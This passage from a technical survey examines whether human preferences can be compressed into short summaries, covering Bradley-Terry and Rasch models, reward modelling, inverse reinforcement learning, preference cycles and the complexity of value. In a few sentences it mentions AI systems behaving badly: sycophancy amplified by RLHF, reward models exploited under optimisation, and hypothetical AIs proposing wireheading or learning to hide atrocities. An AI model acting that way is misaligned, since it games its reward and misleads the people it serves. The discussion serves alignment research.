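The saving grows with the number of items. With 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, but 999 counts of wins are enough, since the 1,000th follows from the total number of comparisons. The machine also needs the schedule, which is how often each pair is compared, because 33 wins in 40 comparisons mean something different from 33 wins in 400. If every pair comes up equally often, the schedule is a single number.

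### Why only the logistic curve works

In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that no other model of independent pairwise choices makes the wins sufficient. The two café records are enough to explain the proof, which Hamilton and colleagues set out in general form. The second record has five more wins for tea over coffee, five more for coffee over juice, and five fewer for tea over juice. If the wins are sufficient, the relative probability of the two records cannot depend on the scores. The records are equally probable when all three drinks are equally popular, so they must always be equally probable, and therefore

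log-odds(tea over coffee) + log-odds(coffee over juice) = log-odds(tea over juice)

If each drink's score is its log-odds against juice, the equation makes the log-odds of tea over coffee equal to the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Like the KPD theorem, this argument assumes a short summary and derives an exponential form. It doesn't require smoothness, because it compares whole records instead of small changes in the data.

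Probit choice, also known as the Thurstone-Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ:

P(i over j) = Φ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

Under the probit model, if tea beats coffee 75 per cent of the time and coffee beats juice 75 per cent of the time, tea beats juice 91.1 per cent of the time instead of 90. The log-odds for tea over juice are no longer the sum of the other two, so the two café records give different evidence. Both favour these probit scores over three equal scores, but the first favours them by a factor almost twice as large. An exact summary for the probit model must keep the results for each pair separately.

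### Test scores

Psychologists met the same problem in marking tests. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The number of correct answers is then a sufficient statistic for ability. On a test with three easy questions and three hard ones, getting only the easy ones right is therefore the same evidence about ability as getting only the hard ones right.

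Erling Andersen, whose condition for discrete data appeared in "The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem", also studied tests with two answer categories in *Sufficient Statistics and Latent Trait Models* (1977). He showed that if ability has a minimal sufficient statistic that does not depend on the questions' parameters, then the statistic must be the number of correct answers and the model must be of the Rasch type.

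A summary that is sufficient whatever the parameters must be computable without knowing them. Suppose some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others, so that the log-odds of a correct answer are aᵢ times the difference between ability and difficulty. If the weights aᵢ are known, the weighted total Σaᵢxᵢ is sufficient, where xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Someone who has to learn the weights from the same test cannot first reduce the answers to that total. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Counting Right Answers* notes that supporters of such models look for evidence about ability in the pattern of answers, not in the raw score.

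Hessen, in *Constant Latent Odds-Ratios Models and the Mantel-Haenszel Null Hypothesis*, describes a wider family of models in which the total score is still sufficient. The family is defined by the condition that the ratio of the odds for any two questions is the same at every level of ability. The log-odds then equal some function of ability, minus the question's difficulty, so the family is essentially the Rasch model with a different scale for ability.

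Similarly, a count of "yes" answers to a questionnaire about values could replace the answers themselves only if every question measured the same trait equally sharply.

### Rewards built from features

Counting wins is useful only if the same items are compared repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that websites that rank chatbots use the Bradley-Terry model with each chatbot as a player in many matches, while developers who train a reward model treat each prompt-response pair as a player, which may have only one match. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, so the scores of different responses have to share some structure.

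The simplest structure is a reward that is linear in d features, r(x) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of option x and θ lists their unknown weights. The log-likelihood is then

θ · Σφ(chosen) − Σ log[exp(θ·φ(a)) + exp(θ·φ(b))]

where a and b are the two options in each comparison. The choices appear only in the first term, so for a known list of comparisons they compress to d totals, the summed features of the winners.

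Suppose flats differ only in whether they have a balcony and whether they have a garden. One tenant chooses a flat with only a balcony over a plain one, a flat with only a garden over a plain one, and a plain flat over one with both. Another tenant makes the opposite choice all three times. Each tenant's three chosen flats have one balcony and one garden in total, so the linear model treats the two tenants' choices as identical evidence.

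The second term makes the record hard to compress because how it changes with θ depends on every pair of options, though not on which options were chosen. Suppose there is one feature and the rejected options have none of it. Four chosen options with 1 unit each favour θ = 2 over θ = 0 by a factor of 9.6. If three have 0.5 units and one has 2.5, the total is the same but the factor is only 6.2.

By the KPD theorem, no other choice of totals avoids this. Suppose the options have one feature, and the difference in that feature between a random pair of options has a smooth, symmetric density q that is positive everywhere. The winner's feature minus the loser's, s, then has density 2q(s) / [1 + exp(−θs)]. These densities satisfy the theorem's conditions and are not an exponential family, so no smooth summary of fixed size is sufficient for θ.

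In practice the totals compress only the results of the comparisons, which were already a small part of the record. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes linear rewards whose features come from the internal activity of a language model, with 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. At 32 bits each, 4,096 totals take about 131,000 bits, while the yes-or-no results of 100,000 comparisons take only 100,000 bits. The features of the options being compared, which are still needed to compute the second term, come to hundreds of millions of numbers.

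Preferences that depend on only a few features have a short description, even though the evidence for them does not. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study rewards in which only k of the d weights are nonzero. Ignoring constants, the smallest achievable error after n comparisons falls from about d/n to about (k/n) log(d/k). If 10 of 4,096 features matter, it falls from about 4,096/n to about 60/n. But nobody knows in advance which 10 matter, so a machine that adds up the features of the chosen options still has to keep all 4,096 totals.

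### When the features are learned

Yao and colleagues treat the features as fixed and known, and note that developers of language models often train the features too. When a neural reward model's features are trained, no fixed list of totals preserves all the evidence in the records. Suppose the reward is tanh(wx), a curve that flattens at both ends, and w is unknown. The evidence about w depends on Σtanh(wx) over the chosen options. The sums for w = 1 and w = 2 do not determine the sum for w = 3, and no finite list of such sums determines all the others for records of every length.

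Totals under the network's current features also go out of date. If training changes what a feature responds to, the machine has to return to the original responses and compute the feature again, which it cannot do if it has discarded them. A sufficiently flexible network can set the difference in reward for each comparison separately, and then even the yes-or-no results cannot be compressed. (Restricting the model to a finite set of candidate rewards would bound the summary, but for a neural network the bound is far too large to use.)

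Developers can return to the linear case by training only the network's last layer and freezing the rest. Given the comparisons, the totals are then sufficient for that layer's weights, but they discard any evidence in the choices about which features the network should have had.

### Learning from behaviour

People also reveal preferences through what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, such as the routes that drivers take. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The researchers described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed the route's reward was a weighted sum of these totals.

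Many distributions over routes match the drivers' average totals. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which has the form derived in "Worlds whose parts depend on one another":

P(route | θ) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

where f(route) is the list of 22 totals. For repeated trips between the same two places, the likelihood depends on the routes only through the sum of these lists. A year of commuting thus compresses to 22 numbers and a count of trips. Trips between different places have different normalising terms, so for a taxi driver the machine must also keep the list of starting points and destinations.

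This compression assumes that human error follows a fixed pattern, in which routes with equal reward are equally likely and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, or about 2.7. If three routes have rewards of −10, −10 and −11, the driver takes them 42, 42 and 16 per cent of the time. The model has no separate term for habit or ignorance. If drivers avoid a new bridge because they haven't heard of it, the model can only represent this as a dislike of some feature of the bridge.

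Under other assumptions about error, the short summary no longer exists. In a rival model, drivers choose noisily at each junction, based on the best route still available down each road. Suppose one road leads straight to the destination, another soon splits into two, and all three routes are equally good. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, but the rival gives the direct road one half and the other two routes one quarter each. The rival model's likelihood depends on the value of the best route from every junction the driver passed, and the 22 totals do not determine how that likelihood varies with θ.

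Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on 7,403 trips held out of training. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven on average, compared with 77.3 per cent for the rival and 72.4 per cent for a model based on travel time alone. It also gave the routes that drivers took about three times the probability that the rival did, as a geometric average. This is some evidence for the model on roads, but a small gain in predicted distance does not show that drivers' errors have the form it assumes.

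In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a different problem with how researchers interpret people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the greater total reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the greater total because it leaves out the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

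Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Regret predicted their human subjects' choices better than total reward did. They kept the logistic curve and changed only its input. But the value of the best possible behaviour is not a linear function of the weights, so the model loses its exponential form and feature totals are no longer sufficient.

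### When no single score fits

All these models assume that one score can represent what people prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that this assumption can fail for a group even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

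With 90 comparisons of each pair, every pair splits 60–30, and each response has 90 wins. People who chose by tossing coins would also give each response about 90 wins. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the three responses equal scores, and anyone who kept only the win totals could not distinguish strong but circular preferences from indifference.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some reward function ranks every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle, though it may not match the size of each majority. They simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent had a cycle.

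They also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses n grows. The probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The theorem requires at least three labellers, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all the responses at random. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, each response has a weight between fixed limits, and a labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.

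These assumptions do not support Liu and colleagues' broad conclusion that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences fully. In the version with weights, the probability that a random labeller ranks response i above response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, so if the weights are all different, the population as a whole has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a limited panel of labellers decides each majority, and many responses have such similar weights that a few votes can change the result. A single cycle among thousands of responses also counts as a failure, even if a reward function ranks nearly every pair correctly.

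Whether real populations have cycles is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found one. Other populations may have none. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences contain no cycle if the number of voters is odd and everyone judges options by their distance from a personal ideal on one shared scale.

An individual's preferences can form cycles too, when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a language model's pooled answers as a mixture of several consistent rankings, any of which may be active in a given conversation.

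A preference cycle can reverse the ranking of two groups of responses, as well as add noise to their scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups. The odds between the groups favour the first on average, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives the first group a lower average score than the second.

### What pooled choices hide

A reward function can also be wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents rank three projects in the order library, pool, car park, and the other 40 per cent rank them pool, car park, library. A majority prefers the library to each of the others. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the wins are:

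| | Library | Pool | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Majority ranks the car park above the pool | 120 | 80 | 100 |

In the first row, the Bradley-Terry model gives the pool the highest score because the pool beats the car park every time. If nobody had been asked about the car park, the library would have come first. In the second row, the majority gets the library into first place by pretending to prefer the car park to the pool.

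*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this in general. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, including the identity of the person choosing. With hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that an item beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any score to any item. Under these conditions, an item's Borda count is its share of wins, and the fit uses only the wins.

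The rule changes when some pairs are compared more often than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score also reflects how the developers chose the pairs, which model of choice they assumed and how they fitted it.

Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions it, and 20 per cent gain 50. Mentioning it gains users 9.2 units on average, but 80 per cent of them prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to favour answers that omit it. A population of identical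 users who each chose against the grant 80 per cent of the time would produce the same record.

More pairwise comparisons do not solve this. If half of all labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, labellers split evenly on every pair, as they would if all six possible rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences among labellers, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

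Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested the method on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which goal each label reflected. The method detected that the labels followed different goals. "Learned summaries in reward models and their failure under optimisation" discusses another option, keeping a separate summary for each person.

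### Evidence and convenience

The logistic curve has some theoretical support. Suppose an item's appeal varies from moment to moment, and a person picks whichever item appeals more at the time. If the appeal is the average of many small impressions, it is approximately normally distributed and the choices follow the probit model. If the appeal is the strongest of many impressions, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. Nobody has shown that people generally choose by the strongest impression rather than the average.

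Ordinary data rarely show which model is right, because the two usually fit almost equally well. In the café, the logistic model predicted that tea would beat juice 90 per cent of the time, and the probit model 91.1 per cent. Even if we knew the other two percentages exactly, it would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of tea with juice to separate these predictions by two standard errors. The wins are sufficient under the logistic model but not under the probit model, so whether they summarise the record exactly depends on a difference that most records are too small to reveal.

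Very large records reveal departures from the logistic model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores predicted, and votes between models from the same company were 1.12 times as decisive. This is probably because people comparing two similar answers concentrate on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the logistic model's errors matter much more for predicting votes between similar models than for ranking.

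Several researchers treat the logistic form as a working approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and says it does not imply that human values are literally a single number. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) develops a learning method that works without a known curve relating rewards to choices, because assuming the wrong curve can noticeably worsen the results.

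On this evidence, the logistic curve is mainly a convenient choice that often ranks items well. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but it is a weak reason to discard the original record. Bakshi and colleagues could detect the extra decisiveness between similar models only because they had the votes for each pair. They could not have found it if Chatbot Arena had kept only each model's wins and the schedule of comparisons, which together are an exact summary under the Bradley-Terry model.

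## Whether human values have few dimensions

The reward functions in the previous section used lists of features that people had already chosen, ranging from 22 features for taxi routes to 4,096 for a language model. Nobody has such a list for human values as a whole. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that the list must in effect be short, because otherwise no machine could learn human values from behaviour. Its author spent a few hours on the question and was confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

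In this argument, a bottleneck compresses the many rewards that could drive a person's behaviour into k numbers, where k is small, and only those numbers affect what the person does. The author claims that learning values from behaviour is hopeless without a bottleneck, that evolution gave the human brain one, and that research on language models already shows signs of it. If so, human inconsistency, which many researchers see as an obstacle to value learning, would be a by-product of compression.

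### How many demonstrations a machine needs

The claim that learning requires a bottleneck relies on a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. A machine watches the expert, estimates the average total of each feature, and looks for a policy with the same totals. With probability 1 − δ, it will do as well as the expert to within ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

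m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · log(2k/δ)

where γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each step. The author sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The author concludes that we are "doomed" if we need 20 billion demonstrations, but that a bottleneck could cut that number by a factor of about 200 and make the problem solvable.

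But the theorem shows only that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor of k:

m ≥ [2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²] · log(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is a third of ε if the machine's other calculations are exact. Abbeel and Ng limit the combined error in all the features, so each feature needs a more accurate estimate as k grows. But the weights add up to 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature, and limiting that largest error is enough. Going from 10 features to 1,000 then less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis applied to Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm.

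The author also sets a much stricter tolerance than intended. The post describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent, but when γ is 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so 0.1 is a tenth of one per cent of the maximum. If we allow an error of 10 per cent, Syed and Schapire's formula requires about 20,000 demonstrations for 1,000 features, not 20 billion.

These theorems guarantee only that the machine performs about as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng point out that it may never recover the expert's reward. For example, a machine can copy a driver's route without learning whether the driver likes the speed or the view, but it needs that information to choose a detour if a road closes. Learning the weights is harder. The results of Yao and colleagues in the previous section imply that learning 1,000 weights takes about 100 times as many comparisons as learning ten, ignoring constants.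 If only ten of the 1,000 matter, but nobody knows which, it takes about five times as many as learning ten. A weaker version of the claim therefore holds, since having few relevant features does help, but only if the machine already has a list of features that includes them.

### What the brain might supply

According to the post, evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour locally. The author doesn't commit to specific channels, but has in mind researcher Steven Byrnes's model of the brain.

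Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) argues that more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "Steering Subsystem" that the genes largely specify. Its reward signals shape what the rest of the brain learns. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may use similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's might reward high social status.

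Byrnes gives some evidence that innate drives matter for ethics. High-functioning sociopaths can correctly answer questions about what is honourable or just, but are not motivated by the answers. Byrnes infers that ordinary moral motivation depends on social instincts that sociopaths lack.

This model does not show that human values are few. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, so a goal like getting out of debt arises from both innate drives and learning. Byrnes does not expect innate circuits to match one-to-one with the words people use for their emotions and drives. Even the innate part may be large, since the bottleneck post mentions that Byrnes talks of thousands of lines of pseudocode.

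Probably the strongest objection came from a commenter on the post. The values a mind learns depend on its experience as well as its reward signal, so a simple signal can produce complicated values. A chess program may receive only one number per game, for a win, draw or loss, yet learn a way of judging positions that takes millions of parameters to store. The commenter also doubted that the genetic bottleneck is needed to explain whatever simplicity human values have, because every effective learning algorithm needs a strong bias towards simplicity.

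*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers a rival account, which its author calls speculative. It proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns without rewards, and that innate reward signals help connect those concepts to behaviour. If so, a complete list of innate drives would do little to help a machine learn what people mean by justice.

### Signs of compression

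Inconsistent choices are weak evidence for a bottleneck. Someone who reduced every option to a single number and always chose the highest would ignore a great deal about the options but never contradict themselves. Contradictory choices can also come from changing moods or carelessness, no matter how many things a person values.

The evidence from language models concerns how a trained network stores preferences. The author quotes a study in which four components of a model's internal activity, accounting for about 15 per cent of the total variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of training on human preferences. In a related experiment, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B predicts and steers the model's choices. When the researchers removed that direction, the remaining activity could no longer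 predict choices on new topics, but it predicted choices on familiar topics almost as well as before. The direction therefore held most of the information that generalised across topics, but other directions also contained information about preferences. Such a direction is a short summary only for a network that already has the relevant concepts, as the elephant example in the first section showed.

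*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also proposes a test on people. Participants would compare pairs of options that involve their values, and researchers would measure how well N comparisons predict further ones. If values have k dimensions, the paper predicts that the benefit of more data will drop off when N is on the order of k log k to k², or about 150 comparisons for k = 10.

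The test is worth running, but its result would be hard to interpret. In standard models, the error from limited data falls roughly as k/N, where k is the number of dimensions and N is the number of data points. This curve has the same shape for every k, so where it seems to bend depends on the noise and the scale of the graph. The choice of questions also limits how many dimensions the test can find. If every option is an apartment described only by its rent and size, a linear model can find at most two dimensions, even if tenants also value other things.

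### Few inputs and a long description

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the thesis that human value is complex, which looks like the opposite of the bottleneck claim. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the thesis in terms of algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. According to the thesis, an AI whose goals were specified by a short program would not do acceptably right things if it could learn nothing more from people.

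The article starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Few of these seem reducible to the others. Suppose a programmer tells an AI to produce worthwhile happiness. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After one correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After another, it suggests a person in a simulated world. The programmer then has to explain that relationships should be with real people. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

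The thesis also holds that no simple principle can replace this long list of facts, and that leaving out a small part of it can destroy most of the value. For example, an AI might understand everything about a good life except that the person living it has to be conscious.

The failure of attempts such as Jeremy Bentham's to reduce all value to pleasure is evidence that human values can't be compressed. A weaker argument is that most long strings of data can't be. Fewer than one in 10²³ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes. But human values are not a random string. Novels and photographs also make long strings, and most of them compress well. The damage from leaving out a value also depends on which value it is, since a future without adventure would be far better than one without consciousness.

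Values can have few dimensions and still be complex, because the number of inputs to a function doesn't determine the length of its description. If a man is given 1,000 numbered songs, whether he likes each song depends on one input, the song's number, but if his likes follow no pattern, it takes 1,000 bits to write them down. The total income of a country with 50 million people has 50 million inputs, but its description is "add them up". Human values might depend on only ten quantities, but if one of them is whether a friendship is genuine, recognising a genuine friendship could take an enormous program.

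Another commenter on the bottleneck post suggested 8 gigabytes as a rough upper limit on the length of an approximate description of goodness, since some language models with 8 billion parameters have a decent grasp of it. A description of that length could still be very complex, even if the model can rate how good something is along a single direction.

The complexity thesis is also compatible with value learning. It does not apply to what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, in which an AI learns its goals from people, and the article treats the complexity of value as a reason to pursue them.

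### What the KPD theorem implies about values

The KPD theorem restricts when evidence can have a short exact summary, given a model of how people's choices depend on their values. It doesn't determine how complex those values are. Values can be simple even when the evidence about them has no short summary, as with the woman in the previous section, whose preferences depended only on her ideal temperature.

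A short summary does limit what we can learn from the evidence. If repeated observations of a person satisfy the theorem's conditions and have a sufficient statistic of k numbers, their distribution has the exponential form. The person's values θ then affect the observations only through f(θ), a list of at most k numbers, so we can't learn anything about θ beyond f(θ), however many observations we collect.

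Suppose a man sets his thermostat each day to his ideal temperature plus normal noise of known variance. The average setting and the number of days summarise everything a year of settings can tell us about that ideal temperature. But the settings tell us nothing about what he thinks is fair. A record of behaviour may therefore have a short summary because it contains little information about the person's values, even if those values are complex.

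### The pointers problem

A list of ten weights is useless to a machine that doesn't know what the weights apply to. Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things like trees, cars and other people, not the raw signals that reach their eyes and ears. The things a person cares about are latent variables in that person's model of the world, and the machine's model may be different.

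People also care about how things are, not only how they seem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. People rank those worlds low only when they notice news of mass graves in the pictures. The AI might then learn that people prefer a genocide that goes unreported to one that is reported.

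Suppose someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the machine uses that person's model of the world, it will make plans for ghosts and may get other predictions wrong too. If it uses its own more accurate model, the person's concern doesn't apply to anything. Wentworth's problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means.

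A summary of values therefore relies on concepts that its writer and reader share. The natural abstraction hypothesis (see "Summaries that people can understand") gives some reason to hope that concepts like "tree" will be shared, because trees have a common pattern that a very different mind could also find useful. There is less reason to hope this for concepts that depend on human psychology or on false beliefs.

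The pointers problem also limits what choices can reveal about a perfectly rational person. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers they will never affect, and their choices won't show it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of a person's values from the limited sample that choices reveal the "value generalization problem", and argues that values have a structure that can help solve it.

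### Separating values from mistakes

Real people also make mistakes, and behaviour alone does not show which of their actions are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all of the person's skills and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if p(R) = π.

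Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs that policy. For example, a woman who drinks tea instead of coffee every morning may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose badly, or have no preference and act from habit.

Observing her for longer doesn't help. All the pairs that fit her policy predict the same behaviour, so they have the same likelihood, and Bayes' rule gives

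P(p, R | behaviour) / P(p′, R′ | behaviour) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

The evidence never changes the relative probability of two such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows the whole policy, which is more than any record of behaviour could provide. A sufficient statistic preserves everything the behaviour reveals about her values, but it can't distinguish between these explanations because the behaviour itself can't.

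For any policy the machine adopts, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, isn't enough to resolve it. Their result assumes that the programming language used to measure simplicity can express a few basic operations briefly. One of the simplest explanations is that people want to do exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other. Another is that they want nothing and follow fixed rules. Every explanation (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite values and pursues them backwards. The mirror image needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple.

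The explanation people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments and examples for this part of their case, but state it as a conjecture.

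Models of choice avoid the problem by making an assumption about how people err. In the Bradley-Terry model, people are always more likely to choose the item with the higher score. Suppose we add a number β for how well they pursue their values, so that the log-odds of choosing i over j are

β(λᵢ − λⱼ)

Reversing the signs of β and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether β is positive and have to assume that it is. A bottleneck doesn't remove this ambiguity, because reversing the signs of all the weights reverses the scores whether there are ten weights or a thousand.

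Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about who is acting irrationally. They hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from enough data. *Reward learning summary* suggests using people's opinions about their values and rationality. It also warns that human values would still be changeable and open to manipulation, and that resolving this is more like defining values than discovering them.

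A commenter there proposed giving more weight to planners that would succeed at a wide range of goals, since evolution would favour them. This would make the mirror image improbable, because a planner that worked against every goal it was given would usually fail. But it would also give more weight to perfect planners, and so to the explanation that people never make mistakes.

### Measuring the number of dimensions

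Some methods for adapting a language model to its user assume that each person's preferences have few dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that these preferences lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface within a larger space of possible preferences.

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to count the preferences in existing data. They took 18,319 choices between pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena and asked the language model GPT-4o why a person might have preferred the chosen answer. This produced 4,469 different reasons, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the data, which covered more than 89 per cent of the reasons. The most common were clarity (48 per cent of choices),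 thoroughness (39 per cent) and accuracy (29 per cent).

They also showed 50 people 20 choices each and asked why the chosen answer had been preferred, letting them select more than one reason from a list. The participants picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70 per cent of the time and "other reasons" 8.35 per cent of the time.

The researchers conclude that 21 categories capture most of the variation in preferences between individuals, but they did not measure that variation. The categories cover most of the reasons that a language model suggested, and the participants were guessing at other people's motives. This doesn't show how well 21 numbers would predict a person's choices. The number 21 also depends on the 1 per cent threshold, and the clarity category alone contains 474 reasons. The data mostly concern what makes a chatbot's answer useful, which is a small part of what people value.

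Moral judgements bear more directly on the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* also analyses human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. The researchers modelled the answers as a mixture of rankings of 50 characters, where each ranking has its own set of Bradley-Terry scores. The effective number of rankings was 2.57 (95 per cent credible interval 2.48 to 2.67). This number is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally.

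This figure comes from the pooled answers of many people, so it may reflect disagreement between them rather than several values within each person. A high number may also not reflect values. When the researchers asked language models which of two American cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 2.99 and Qwen 2.5 14B had 3.03, although there is only one correct ranking of the cities by population.

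The effective number of rankings, 2.57, is not the number of dimensions. An effective number of 2.57 requires at least three rankings, and each ranking has 49 free scores, one fewer than the number of characters. The fitted model therefore uses at least 147 scores to describe judgements about 50 characters in one kind of accident. The analysis did not test whether a few features of the characters, such as age, could replace those scores.

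## Learned summaries in reward models and their failure under optimisation

Several groups of researchers have compressed people's preferences into a paragraph about each user, a list of written principles, or a short vector inside a reward model. They judge these summaries mainly by how well the summaries predict new choices, which is a weaker test than sufficiency. Even a reward that predicts choices very well can fail when a system maximises it, because the system may produce outcomes unlike any in the training data.

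### A written summary of each user

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), which tailors a reward model's predictions to each user instead of pooling everyone's choices. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a few sentences about what the user prefers. The reward model reads this summary together with two possible responses and predicts the user's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula.

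The researchers alternate between training the reward model and training the summariser. The reward model learns from users' choices, and the summariser gets a higher reward when its summary leads the reward model to assign a higher probability to the response the user chose. After training, the summariser mentions that a user loves cats, where before it might have described the same user as someone who likes short, factual answers.

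The table gives the percentage of choices that a small reward model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50.

| Test | No user information | Full history | PLUS summary | User's preferences stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 44.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | 58.1 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
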